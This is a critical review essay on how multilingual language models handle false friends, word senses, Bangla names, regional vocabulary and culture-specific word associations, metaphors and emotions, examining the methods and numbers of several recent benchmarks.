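*Gift* means a present in English and poison in German. Linguists call such pairs interlingual homographs, or false friends. They are useful for studying interference because the two meanings are easy to tell apart. When Körner and colleagues had EuroLLM translate French *coin* ("corner") into English, it wrote "coin". It may have read the French word as English, or it may just have copied the letters, which small models learn to do before they learn to translate.

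*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five models on 1,260 word pairs, each with an English word and a Spanish, French or German one. A third of the pairs were homographs, with identical or similar spellings. The first task was to judge whether the two words had the same meaning, and guessing would score 50%.

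| Model | Similar spelling, same meaning | Different spelling, same meaning | Similar spelling, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99% | 65% | 37% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 72% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 | 94% | 72% | 29% |
| BLOOMZ | 22% | 10% | 90% |

Mistral and the two newer Llama models seem to have classified the pairs largely by spelling. Llama 2 scored 55% on the homographs. BLOOMZ appears to do well on them only because it labeled nearly every pair "different".

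In another test, the models had to choose between two definitions, and for a homograph the wrong one was the meaning of its English lookalike. For Spanish *embarazada*, the choices were "pregnant" and "embarrassed". If English meanings interfered, the models should have done worse on homographs than on other words. Llama 3.1's accuracy was about seven percentage points lower on homographs in French, but only one or two points lower in Spanish and German. These scores may not measure knowledge of meanings well. Llama 3.1 did worse on English words than on French or Spanish ones, and Llama 2 scored about 20% in English, far below chance, which suggests that it misinterpreted the question format.

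The clearest sign of English dominance came when the researchers put homographs into sentences in the wrong language. For example, "She bought a colorful balón for her child" contains the Spanish word for "ball" where an English reader expects "balloon". Trained linguists judged from Llama 3.1's explanations which meaning it had used. For French, German and Spanish words in English sentences, it used the English meaning in 60% to 69% of cases, which could simply be good use of context. But it also used the English meaning in 62% of cases when an English word appeared in a French, German or Spanish sentence, where the context called for that language's meaning.

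So the models usually gave the word its English meaning, whatever the language of the surrounding text. However, the sentences are artificial. French, German and Spanish writers do use English words with their English meanings, so a model that has read a lot of such text has some reason to expect this.

### Five meanings for every word

Badanin and colleagues, who coined the term "language spilling", tried to measure on a larger scale how often models carry English senses into other languages. They took 100 English words with many senses, such as *head*, *line* and *stock*, and had GPT-4o translate them into Russian, French, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, German, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi. They then asked 16 models, in each of these languages, for exactly five distinct meanings of each translated word, with three example sentences per meaning. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared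 each meaning with dictionary entries and marked it valid or invalid. The spilling rate is the percentage of meanings marked invalid.

Average rates ran from 20% for Apertus 70B to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Average, nine languages | German | French | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 20% | 12% | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| o3-mini | 21% | 13% | 15% | 42% | 23% |
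| Qwen 3 8B | 21% | 20% | 19% | 33% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 19% | 17% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 17% | 18% | 43% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 17% | 20% | 37% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 33% | 34% | 47% | 54% |

A high rate of invalid meanings doesn't necessarily mean that a model misunderstands the language. If a word has only three meanings, even a perfect model that follows the instruction to give five must invent two, for a rate of 40%. English *head* has many senses, but its counterpart in another language may have fewer. Badanin and colleagues acknowledge this and use the rate only to compare models, which are all tested on the same words. They argue that stronger models run out of real meanings later, though the rate counts invalid meanings regardless of their order.

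Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Spanish had an average rate of about 41%, roughly twice those of French, Portuguese and Italian. Models are unlikely to perform so much worse in Spanish than in closely related languages, given how much Spanish text there is. The dictionaries are a more likely reason, since each language had a different one, and Badanin and colleagues list gaps in dictionary coverage among the possible explanations.

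The judge, Gemini, made mistakes too, and native speakers agreed with its decisions 77% of the time. Gemini marked only about a quarter of the meanings invalid. If the native speakers rejected a similar share, a judge that accepted every meaning would have agreed with them almost as often, about 75% of the time. Four judge models ranked the 16 models almost identically, so the ranking doesn't depend on Gemini alone. But the judges agreed with each other more often than with people, so they may have made some of the same errors.

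Apertus 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but Apertus's training data were probably much more multilingual, and its rate was eight points lower. That fits the imbalance account. However, Qwen 3 8B, a far smaller model, came within two points of Apertus, although Takase and Honda estimated that Qwen 3's training data were about 73% English. Badanin and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation with training data because few developers publish the figures.

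### How many of the invalid meanings came from English?

An invalid meaning may be an English sense, an invention, or a real sense missing from the dictionary. To find out how many were English, Badanin and colleagues took the meanings that the judge had rejected for Llama models, translated them into English, and had the judge check them against an English dictionary. The judge accepted about 70%, and the researchers infer that English interference was a dominant source of error.

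That inference needs a baseline. The benchmark uses English words with an unusually large number of senses, so their dictionary entries cover a lot of ground, and the judge had instructions to accept meanings that were merely close. Some invented meanings would match an English sense by luck. Suppose a share *t* of the rejected meanings really came from English and all of these matched, while the rest matched at a chance rate *b*. Then

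t + (1 − t) × b = 0.70

The share of rejected meanings that came from English depends on how many of the others would match by chance. If 20% would, the share is about 63%. If half would, it is 40%, and if 70% would, it is zero. Badanin and colleagues don't report the chance rate, so their result is consistent with all three shares.

The problem is worse when a dictionary omits a meaning. Many languages extend the word for a body part or a path in similar ways, so a meaning missing from the French dictionary may well appear in the English one. The method would then count it as English interference, even if French speakers use it every day.

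Comparing the same rejected meanings with entries in a third language could provide a baseline. If meanings rejected for French matched the English entries 70% of the time and equally long German or Italian entries only 30% of the time, English would be the likely source of many of them. Native speakers could first remove any meanings that are correct. Letting models stop when they run out of meanings would also help, since a model required to give a fifth meaning for *cravate* will probably make one up.

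Some individual errors are convincing evidence of English influence even without a baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 used the Chinese word for a matchstick in a sentence about an important football match. GPT-4o mini used the Japanese word for a financial bank in a sentence about cherry blossoms in spring, where it needed the word for a riverbank. These errors are hard to explain without the English words *match* and *bank*, which each cover both meanings.

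Neither word is among the benchmark's 100, nor are *tie* and most of the other printed examples, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur. A benchmark built only from accidental pairs like these would be smaller, but far fewer of its errors would have an explanation other than the influence of English. It could also test whether models make such errors in ordinary writing, when they aren't asked to list five meanings.

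## Can models choose the local sense from context?

In word sense disambiguation, a model has to pick the right sense of a word in a given sentence, which is a more natural test than listing the word's meanings. Researchers have tested software on this task in English for decades, but few of their tests focus on senses that depend on a local custom. Shuvo's 2026 benchmark does, using Bangla words like *maya*, which is both a girl's name and a word for compassion.

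### One word, twice in a sentence

Each of the benchmark's 1,516 sentences uses one word twice, with a different reading each time. A native speaker of Bangla picked the words, looking for common given names that are also ordinary nouns. Three recent models (Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then wrote the sentences and an explanation of each reading. Each model checked another's work, and two native speakers reviewed every sentence and corrected mistakes.

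The model must label each occurrence as Name, Concept, Emotion, Emotional State, Collective State or Spiritual. About three quarters of the sentences pair a name with another reading. The remaining 364 contain no name and contrast other readings, such as a concept and an emotion.

One sentence uses *gagan* twice, first as a given name and then as a word for the sky. Roughly translated, it describes Gagan watching the sunset from a beach and realising that ancient verse used "gagan" for this same sky. The correct labels are Name and then Concept, so a model that labels both as Concept has missed the name.

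Shuvo's main measure, the dominant-bias rate, is the percentage of names that a model misses:

bias = (names missed ÷ all names) × 100

This bias measure counts errors in only one direction. A model that always answered Name would have a bias of zero, even though it would never get both labels in a sentence right. The share of sentences with both labels correct is a useful second measure.

Shuvo argues that only cultural knowledge can separate the two readings, because frequency and the surrounding words don't help. But the surrounding words do help in the Gagan sentence. Only a person can realise something, and the second *gagan* is in quotation marks next to another word for the sky. A reader who didn't know the Bengali custom of naming children after things in nature could still label both correctly. In other sentences from the benchmark, a title such as *didi* ("elder sister") follows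 the name. The test may therefore measure a model's use of grammatical clues as much as its knowledge of the culture.

### What the models missed

Shuvo first gave the models instructions but no examples. An invalid answer in the table is one with a label outside the six.

| Model | Names missed | Invalid answers | Both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.5% | 52.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
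| Ministral 3B | 62.5% | 41.3% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 100% | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| TituLLM 1B | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.35% | 0.65% | 43.9% |

The five open models, which have 1 to 3 billion parameters, missed between 62.5% and 100% of the names. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024, missed about one in six. Shuvo concludes that models default to reading the name as the ordinary noun.

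The invalid answers make that conclusion less certain for the small models. TituLLM never gave a fully valid answer, yet its bias is 100%, so an invalid answer can evidently count as a missed name. Most of the percentages for the other models fit a test set of 155 sentences containing 104 names, of which Qwen missed 66. If every invalid answer missed the name and the invalid answers were spread evenly across the sentences, about 55 of Qwen's 66 misses would have come from invalid answers, and it would have missed 11 of the other 49 names, or 22%. The same calculation gives about 42% for Llama. The true figures may be higher, because some invalid answers may have had the wrong label only on the other occurrence of the word. GPT-4o-mini gave almost no invalid answers, so its 16.35% is the most reliable figure in the table.

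TituLLM was built for Bangla, and Shuvo takes its failure as evidence that training on a language doesn't by itself give a model cultural understanding. But TituLLM reportedly never followed the instruction to choose from six labels, so its failure is very little evidence about its cultural understanding. The published results are also inconsistent, because it couldn't have got both labels right in 0.1% of sentences if all its answers were invalid.

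Tests that don't rely on instructions can give different results. In *Pole or Vector?*, Shuvo, Antor and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of Bangla sentences, one correct and one with a verb combination that Bangla doesn't allow, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. A small Bangla-only model assigned the correct sentence a higher probability 88% of the time, compared with 74% for Qwen 2.5 7B. BLOOM, a multilingual model whose training data included Bangla, scored 87%. Yet BLOOMZ, the version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, scored only 61% on a separate set of yes-or-no questions, and answered yes to 78% of them. Shuvo and colleagues warn that prompting alone may underestimate models' knowledge of Bangla. A fairer test of TituLLM would give it the start of a sentence about Gagan and compare the probabilities of continuations that suit a person with those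 that suit the sky.

### Arguing for both readings

Shuvo then tried two remedies. The first is a longer prompt that has the model explain why each occurrence could be a name and why it could be something else before deciding. The idea is that a model may have learned the name but default to the usual reading without first considering it. The second is further training, which the next part describes. The table shows the percentage of names missed with each remedy and with a prompt containing a few solved examples.

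| Model | No examples | A few examples | Arguing both readings | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.5% | 23.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.4% | 22.1% | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| TituLLM 1B | 100% | 40.2% | 92.1% | 4.2% |
| Ministral 3B | 62.5% | 60.6% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | 100% | 39.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.35% | 2.9% | – | – |

Prompting Qwen to argue for both readings nearly eliminated its bias, but it also eliminated its invalid answers, which had made up more than half of its responses, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. Its scores imply that it correctly labelled 101 of the 104 names but still only 61 of the 206 other occurrences (about 30%). The new prompt may have made it more likely to answer Name in general.

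Llama's performance got worse. Its long arguments often didn't end with labels in the required form, so those answers were discarded in scoring. This may explain only part of the decline, because the share of invalid answers rose only from 40% to 43%, while the share of missed names rose by about ten percentage points.

A few examples helped Llama much more, and reduced GPT-4o-mini's misses from 17 names to 3. A handful of examples can't teach a model many Bengali names, so GPT-4o-mini could probably recognize most of these names already but had misinterpreted the Name label.

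Reasoning about the options first also seems to help weaker models with ordinary words. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?* (2024), weaker models tended to do better when they wrote a definition of each sense before choosing one, but GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, gained nothing. If Bangla follows the same pattern, the longer prompt would help a strong model less.

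### Training on explanations

For the other remedy, Shuvo trained three of the small models further on about 1,180 of the benchmark's sentences. The models learned to explain each reading before giving the labels, using reasoning written by stronger models as examples (a form of distillation). The training reduced the bias to at most 4.2%, and the models got both labels right in 82% to 88% of sentences. TituLLM, which had failed every earlier test, had the highest score.

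To test whether the explanations mattered, Shuvo also trained Qwen on the labels alone. Qwen still missed 34.6% of names and got both labels right in 41% of sentences, compared with 85% after training on explanations. Shuvo concludes that only the explanations taught Qwen to reason about the two readings.

The comparison looks less convincing because something may have gone wrong in the training run. After training on labels, Qwen still gave invalid answers 36% of the time, although keeping to the six allowed labels is normally the easiest thing for a model to learn from such training. The trained model also missed far more names than the untrained Qwen did with the longer prompt. One comparison on one small model can't rule out a poor choice of training settings.

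The test sentences may also have been too similar to the training sentences. Shuvo divided the sentences at random, so a model tested on one Gagan sentence may have trained on several others. The same three models wrote both sets, which probably share many patterns. In one experiment in *Pole or Vector?*, by contrast, Shuvo and colleagues put each main verb in either the training set or the test set, but not both. Doing the same with names would show whether a model had learned the naming custom or just a list of words that can be names.

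Even after training, the models were less reliable on the finer distinctions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, all three models scored at least 0.98 for Name, but scores went as low as 0.59 for Emotion and 0.62 for Spiritual. These are two of the rarest labels, so the models had fewer examples to learn from.

*Inspicio* (2026) notes in a summary of recent research that small models with extra training also beat larger prompted models on ordinary word senses. Better results after training therefore don't show that the original difficulty was cultural.

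### Nobody counted the senses

Shuvo attributes the bias to a shortage of relevant cultural knowledge in the models' training data. This fits the argument that prediction favours frequent senses, but Shuvo assumes that the noun is the dominant sense without measuring how often either sense appears in any training text.

For *gagan*, that assumption may be wrong. The benchmark's sentence associates the noun with ancient verse, so the name may be more common on today's web. If models missed names even when the name was the more common reading, frequency would be a poor explanation. Models might instead default to a dictionary meaning whenever someone asks what a word means. A labelled count like the one suggested for *makloube* would help show which explanation is right.

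Shuvo also didn't test any leading model of 2026. Three strong models wrote the sentences, which suggests they can produce both readings of a word. But writing a sentence for two chosen readings may be easier than recognising them in someone else's text, and human reviewers corrected an unknown number of their mistakes. Testing leading models that didn't help write the benchmark would give a clearer answer.

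### The same difficulty in English

Small models also struggle with ordinary English words. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could choose the right dictionary definition of a word in a sentence. A rule that always chose the most frequent sense scored 65.2 out of 100. The hardest items in the table are those that every specialised system in earlier research got wrong.

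| Model | Standard test | Definitions in random order | Hardest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3 | 40.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.4 | 64.2 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 79.7 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 81.3 | 45.6 |

Llama 3.2 3B, which missed 65% of the Bangla names, beat the most-frequent-sense rule by only three points in English, and fell below it when the definitions were in random order. WordNet, the dictionary used in the test, usually lists common senses first, so a model that tends to pick definitions near the top of the list will often be right. A model this weak at English senses would probably do badly on Bangla names even if they required no cultural knowledge.

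Larger models also made surprising mistakes. In a sentence where a stranger "started to cross the street", GPT-4o chose the definition of "started" about jumping in surprise. But choosing from a fixed list can hide what a model understands. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B explained words freely, human judges accepted up to 98% of the explanations. The same problem could affect the Bangla benchmark, where a model might understand *maya* as compassion but label it Emotional State instead of Emotion. Given a few examples, GPT-4o-mini missed only 3% of names but got both labels right in only half the sentences.

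Newer models are much better at the English task. On a corrected version of the same test, Philippov and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 82.7% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, one of the models that wrote the Bangla sentences, did so 95.2% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's results on Bangla names are therefore a poor guide to what leading models could do in 2026. However, *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, a survey of recent work, concludes that models still often misclassify senses other than the main one.

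Even strong models can fail to recognize people's names in English text. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, company, mineral, disease or bacterium. *Versache*, for instance, is one letter away from the fashion house Versace. They put the names into short English texts that could be about either a person or a thing. OpenAI's GPT-5 detected 97% of popular American names but only 72% of these unusual ones, and 12% of those resembling minerals.

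The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and people found them hard too. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised about two thirds of a selection of names that models often miss, and they mistook 40% of the non-human controls, such as places and companies, for people. Missing unusual names is therefore not limited to models or to Bangla.

Researchers could run a comparable test in English with names like Grace, Hope and Joy. They could write sentences in which, for example, a woman called Grace shows grace, and give them to the same small models with the same instructions. If the models missed as many names as in Bangla, the difficulty would be general. If they missed far fewer, the cause could be either the models' weaker Bangla or their unfamiliarity with Bengali naming customs. To separate these causes, researchers would also need to test Bangla words whose senses have nothing to do with customs.

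### Bangla without the customs

The compound verbs in *Pole or Vector?* come close to that. In Bangla, a second verb can lose its usual meaning and slightly change the meaning of the first. *Likhe phello* combines "write" and "throw" but means that someone finished writing. In other sentences the same second verb does mean "throw", so a translator has to use the context.

Shuvo and colleagues had models translate both kinds of sentence into English. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all from 2024, wrongly added the literal meaning in 15% to 20% of the sentences where the second verb had lost it. Gemma translated a sentence about a woman burning up a letter in anger as one about a man throwing a letter. The models did worst on *mora* ("die"), which can express that an effort is futile. Qwen translated it literally up to 55% of the time.

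These errors have the same form as the missed names, but they involve only Bangla grammar, not a naming custom or other tradition. BanglaT5, a system built to translate Bangla, made the mistake in 2.8% of sentences, so the difficulty isn't inherent in the language. Small general-purpose models may therefore miss the names at least partly because they are weak at Bangla.

For each of five encoders, Shuvo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the two uses apart using the encoder's internal numbers. On sentence pairs where the word before the verb didn't give away the use, the classifier was right 80% to 93% of the time, compared with 49% to 60% for encoders whose numbers were random. Models can thus learn the distinction from the text they train on. The researchers didn't examine the translating models this way, so those models may never have learned the distinction, or may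 have learned it and failed to use it.

Bangla idioms may be harder still. *When Words Don't Mean What They Say* (2026) presents a collection of 10,361 of them. Shuvo and colleagues report that no model they tested exceeded 50% accuracy, while people reached 83.4%. This gap of at least 33 points is much wider than the one in English, where a human expert scored 91 and GPT-4o scored 82.5 on a sample of 400 items from Meconi's test. But idioms are harder than single words, so this comparison exaggerates any effect of the language. Each idiom in the collection has labels for its cultural and religious content, which researchers could use to check whether models do worse on idioms that refer to a local custom than on equally common ones that don't.

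### Regional words

Regional varieties also help separate language from culture, since a model may handle the standard language well and still fail on local words. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) tested nine models on Bavarian words and their standard German counterparts. The models did best on nouns and on pairs that looked alike. They seem to have relied partly on resemblance to standard German, which would cause errors when a familiar-looking word has a different meaning in Bavaria.

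Context helped the models with one task but not with another, even when the words were the same. Example sentences improved the models' translations of Bavarian words but made the models worse at recognising that a Bavarian word was a variant of a German one.

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tests models on 934 Spanish words and expressions. It cites earlier research in which models recognised the Spanish of Spain and the Río de la Plata region, around Buenos Aires and Montevideo, more easily than Andean, Mexican or Central American Spanish. The amount of text about each country doesn't obviously explain this, since Argentina and Mexico had equal shares of the Spanish sample from CulturaX. Argentine Spanish has some conspicuous verb forms, which may make it easier to identify. Recognising where a text comes from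 is also easier than knowing what its words mean there.

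## Do models share a culture's associations with a word?

A model can choose the right sense of a word in every sentence and still miss the word's associations, such as the anger that *red* suggests to many Britons. Researchers can test for these associations by giving a model the cue words that psychologists give people and checking which cultural group's answers it matches best.

### The word-association test

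Dai and colleagues built such a test from the Small World of Words, an online project that collects word associations. Participants give up to three associations for each cue word. More than 90,000 people in English-speaking countries have contributed to the English version, and the Chinese version draws mainly on people in mainland China. The researchers kept 881 cue words that appear in both versions and compiled ranked lists of answers for four groups: the United States, Britain, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China.

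The test used only cues with a counterpart in the other language, which excludes words like *yuan*. It may therefore understate how much associations differ between English and Chinese speakers.

The researchers tested two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each model an unfinished sentence stating that people often associate the cue word with the following words, then ranked candidate words by the probability the model gave them over the next few tokens. A ranking can cover many of a group's associations at once, while a single answer would show little about how well a model matches the whole group.

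The score gives more weight to associations that more people share. If *i* is an association's rank in the human list, then

score = (sum of 1/*i* for the human associations in the model's top *K*) ÷ (sum of 1/*i* for all the human associations)

Suppose a group's list for "bread" is butter, toast, oven and jam, in that order. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 25/12. If the model's top three words are "flour", "oven" and "butter", its score is 1/3 + 1 divided by 25/12, or 64%. If its top three are "flour", "toast" and "jam", its score is 36%. Both lists contain two of the four human answers, but the first scores higher because it includes "butter", the most common human answer.

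On each model's top ten words, Llama scored 29% for the United States, 25% for Britain, 23% for Oceania and 18% for China. Qwen scored 26%, 22%, 21% and 17%. The order was the same with the top three, five or twenty words. Dai and colleagues conclude that both models lean towards American culture.

### How much of the gap is cultural?

Language and tokenisation can't explain the differences among the three English-speaking groups, because the models had the same prompt for all of them, but the number of respondents might. Americans are the largest group in the English data, while Dai and colleagues pooled Australians and New Zealanders because there were relatively few. A list based on few people is noisier, since a word that two of them happen to share can end up near the top. Even a model with no cultural leaning would then fit the American list best. They cut the lists to the same length,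 but that doesn't remove the difference in noise, as drawing the same number of respondents from each group would.

Noise is a less likely explanation for the Chinese gap, because the Chinese version has more than two million responses to 10,192 cues, or about 200 per cue. Language differs along with culture in this comparison, but Dai and colleagues tested the prompt language separately and concluded that culture was responsible for the gap.

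Their results with CultureLLM, a method that trains models on survey answers about values, suggest that language matters too. The Llama version scored 25% on American associations and 1% on Chinese ones. The 1% score looks more like a failure to handle Chinese text than unfamiliarity with Chinese culture.

Tokenisation may contribute by affecting how words are scored. When a candidate word has several tokens, its score is the average of their probabilities. The Chinese words for "train" (*huǒchē*) and "rocket" (*huǒjiàn*) both begin with the character for fire. If a model's vocabulary splits them into characters and the model strongly expects the first one, that character raises both words' scores, so a wrong word can push a right one out of the top ten. This happens less often with common English words, which usually have a single token.

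With the basic prompt, Qwen did no better than Llama in Chinese. It did better, by 32% to 23%, only when the prompt named the culture. Qwen should have an advantage in Chinese whether the main problem is tokenisation or imbalanced training data, because its vocabulary has more Chinese tokens and its Chinese developer probably used much more Chinese text. Qwen may have learned more Chinese associations than it uses by default.

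### Steering a model towards a culture

To improve the match, Dai and colleagues developed CultureSteer, which adjusts the model's internal numbers instead of the prompt. Just before the model predicts a token, CultureSteer changes its final embedding *h* to

*h* + ε*hW*

Here *W* is a table of numbers learned separately for each culture, and ε is a small constant (0.001) that limits the size of the change. If a user selects "Britain", the program applies the British table, so the prompt doesn't have to mention Britain.

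The researchers trained the tables on human associations for 70% of the cue words and tested them on the other 30%. They also trained the underlying model further on the same associations. The table shows scores for the top ten words.

| Group | Llama, basic prompt | Llama, culture named | Llama, CultureSteer | Qwen, basic prompt | Qwen, culture named | Qwen, CultureSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
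| United States | 29% | 49% | 68% | 26% | 39% | 60% |
| Britain | 25% | 40% | 51% | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| Oceania | 23% | 37% | 48% | 21% | 29% | 42% |
| China | 18% | 23% | 27% | 17% | 32% | 45% |

CultureSteer had the best score for every group, but it had been trained on the same kind of data as the test, while the prompts gave the models no examples of human associations. When Dai and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, most of the gain came from the further training on human associations, except for Qwen on Chinese associations. So for the English-speaking groups, the improvement may come mostly from learning how people answer an association test, and only partly from learning how Britons differ from Americans.

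Naming the United States in the prompt raised Llama's fit with Americans by 20 percentage points. The instruction should have made little difference if Llama already answered like an American by default, so much of the low default score must come from something else, such as how the model handles the basic prompt.

Training also widened the gaps among the English-speaking groups. Llama did better on American associations than on Oceanian ones by 6 points before training and by 20 points after, even though each group had its own table. The smaller groups' lists may be noisier and offer less to learn from, which would explain the wider gap. For Qwen, however, training almost closed the gap between China and Britain, and China came out slightly ahead when the researchers counted the top twenty words.

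Training a model on a culture's values doesn't seem to be enough to make it reproduce that culture's associations. Averaged over the four groups, the two CultureLLM models scored below the ordinary Llama and Qwen with the basic prompt.

### Whose metaphors does a model use by default?

Associations also shape the images writers choose for metaphors. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a culturally grounded metaphor. Each prompt covered time, death, success, family or freedom, and named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country. The researchers collected 20 answers for each combination, for a total of 600 metaphors, all in English.

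The researchers turned each metaphor into an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each combination. Then they checked whether the metaphors written when no country was named were closer to the American ones or to another country's.

| Concept | Closer to the American metaphors than to those of | Closer than the American metaphors to those of |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
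| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

Six of the 20 comparisons favoured the United States, two favoured another country, and twelve showed no clear difference. The results for "success" and "freedom" were the weakest statistically, and in 20 comparisons one or two differences could easily appear by chance. That leaves an American leaning for "time" and "death", which doesn't support a general claim that the model's default is American.

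Even for death, the default metaphors may be close to the American ones because neither set has one dominant local image, rather than because the default is especially American. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot shattering and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from the Hindu philosophy of Advaita Vedanta. When it named China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an image from an old idiom. Metaphors this specific will be far from almost any general-purpose metaphor.

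Chang and colleagues also didn't collect metaphors from people. The "American" metaphors in their study are the ones Gemini writes when the prompt names the United States. The study therefore compares Gemini with itself and can't show whose associations the model shares.

Although the clay pot is an authentically Indian image rather than a generic or English one, it is still a kind of oversimplification. The model has reduced a whole country's ways of talking about death to its most famous metaphor, much as dominant-sense bias reduces a word to its most frequent sense. It doesn't always do this, since its metaphors for success in India included stepwells, handwoven textiles and training in classical music.

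The language of the prompt may matter as much as the country it names. *StereoTales* (2026) found that the harmful associations models make with groups of people in open-ended writing changed substantially with the prompt's language. These associations were more alike for languages from the same cultural region, and the number of them had no clear relation to how much training text a language had. The paper concludes that models adopt the cultural frame of the prompt's language rather than applying one English-dominated set of stereotypes everywhere. This is evidence against assuming that English associations always dominate, although stereotypes about people are not the same as associations with ordinary words.

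### What would people feel?

A word's associations include feelings, which a model can miss or exaggerate. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared people's associations with emotional words to those of language models. The overlap was moderate, and the models tended to amplify the emotion in the cue word and give more predictable answers than people did.

Languages differ more on some aspects of feeling than on others. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) used people's ratings of thousands of words to find the directions in Polish and English embeddings that correspond to pleasantness and to the sense of being in control. The two languages' directions for pleasantness were very similar, at about 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical, but their directions for control were only about 0.68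 similar. Some of the difference may come from the word lists and texts used, but the results suggest that a model could judge correctly whether a word is pleasant and still miss much of its feeling.

Earlier work compared XLM-RoBERTa's embeddings of emotion words. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict how people in six countries feel about events, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping or seeing someone wear black to a wedding. They wrote 400 questions in English, had them translated, and recruited at least five native speakers in each country to answer with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. For each question, they treated the most common answer in a country as the correct one for that country.

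People in different countries often disagreed. The correct answers for Germany and India matched on only 29% of questions, and even the most similar pairs matched on only 55%. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the correct answer.

| Country | English, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 60% | – |
| Mexico | 63% | 64% | 65% |
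| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 55% | 48% |
| Ethiopia | 48% | 54% | 29% |
| Germany | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| India | 37% | 40% | 40% |

Belay and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower for some countries because their cultures are less common in training data. They didn't measure training data, and the mix of correct answers could also explain the differences. "Neutral" was the correct answer to 87% of the questions for Germany, 58% for the Emirates and about half for the United States. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored higher than GPT-4 for Germany and the Emirates, and no model scored above 72% for Germany. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how readily a model answers "neutral", which may have little to do with culture.

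The German answers are also odd. The correct reaction to getting into medical school was "neutral" for Germany and joy for the other five countries. It's hard to believe that most Germans would feel nothing, so German respondents may have interpreted the label differently or taken less care over the task.

Naming the country helped GPT-4 only slightly in English. In Hindi, the paper's tables show GPT-4's accuracy falling from 41% to 40% when the prompt named India, although the paper also reports a 21% gain from naming it. In six of the paper's seven printed examples, GPT-4 predicted the same emotion for all six countries. For example, it predicted anger in every country at parents who arrange a marriage without asking, but anger was the most common answer only in the United States and the Emirates. In the other four countries, the most common answer was "neutral". The researchers may have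 picked these examples to illustrate the problem, but the examples show that a model can miss a cultural difference even when the prompt names the country.

### Concepts without counterparts

The association test covers only words with a match in both languages. SAGE, Guo and colleagues' benchmark, also includes concepts with no counterpart, such as *yuan*. Four experts selected 210 core concepts, and the researchers wrote 4,530 questions about them in Chinese and Spanish, most of them multiple choice. Each question describes a situation, such as a conversation at a festival or an art exhibition, in which people from different cultures might misunderstand each other. The description doesn't name the concept, so the model has to infer it.

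GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 41% in Chinese and 40% in Spanish. Guo and colleagues then added information to the prompt.

| Model | Language | No information | One-sentence definition | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Spanish | 40% | 75% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 40% | 49% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Spanish | 25% | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | Chinese | 23% | 55% | 89% |
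| Qwen3-14B | Spanish | 32% | 48% | 76% |

Guo and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models often have the cultural knowledge but fail to apply it. The detailed explanations are weak evidence for this because they describe how the cultures differ and may reveal much of the answer. GPT-4o's improvement with a one-sentence definition is more interesting, but a definition both identifies the concept involved in the situation and explains what it means. Giving only the concept's name, such as *yuan*, would separate these two effects. If the name alone raised GPT-4o's score to about 85%, the model must already have learned the meaning.

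The lowest scores probably reflect missing answers rather than understanding. A small Llama model scored 4% in Chinese and 3% in Spanish, although guessing on the true-or-false questions alone would earn about 10%. The researchers counted missing answers as wrong, and this model presumably often failed to answer in the required form.

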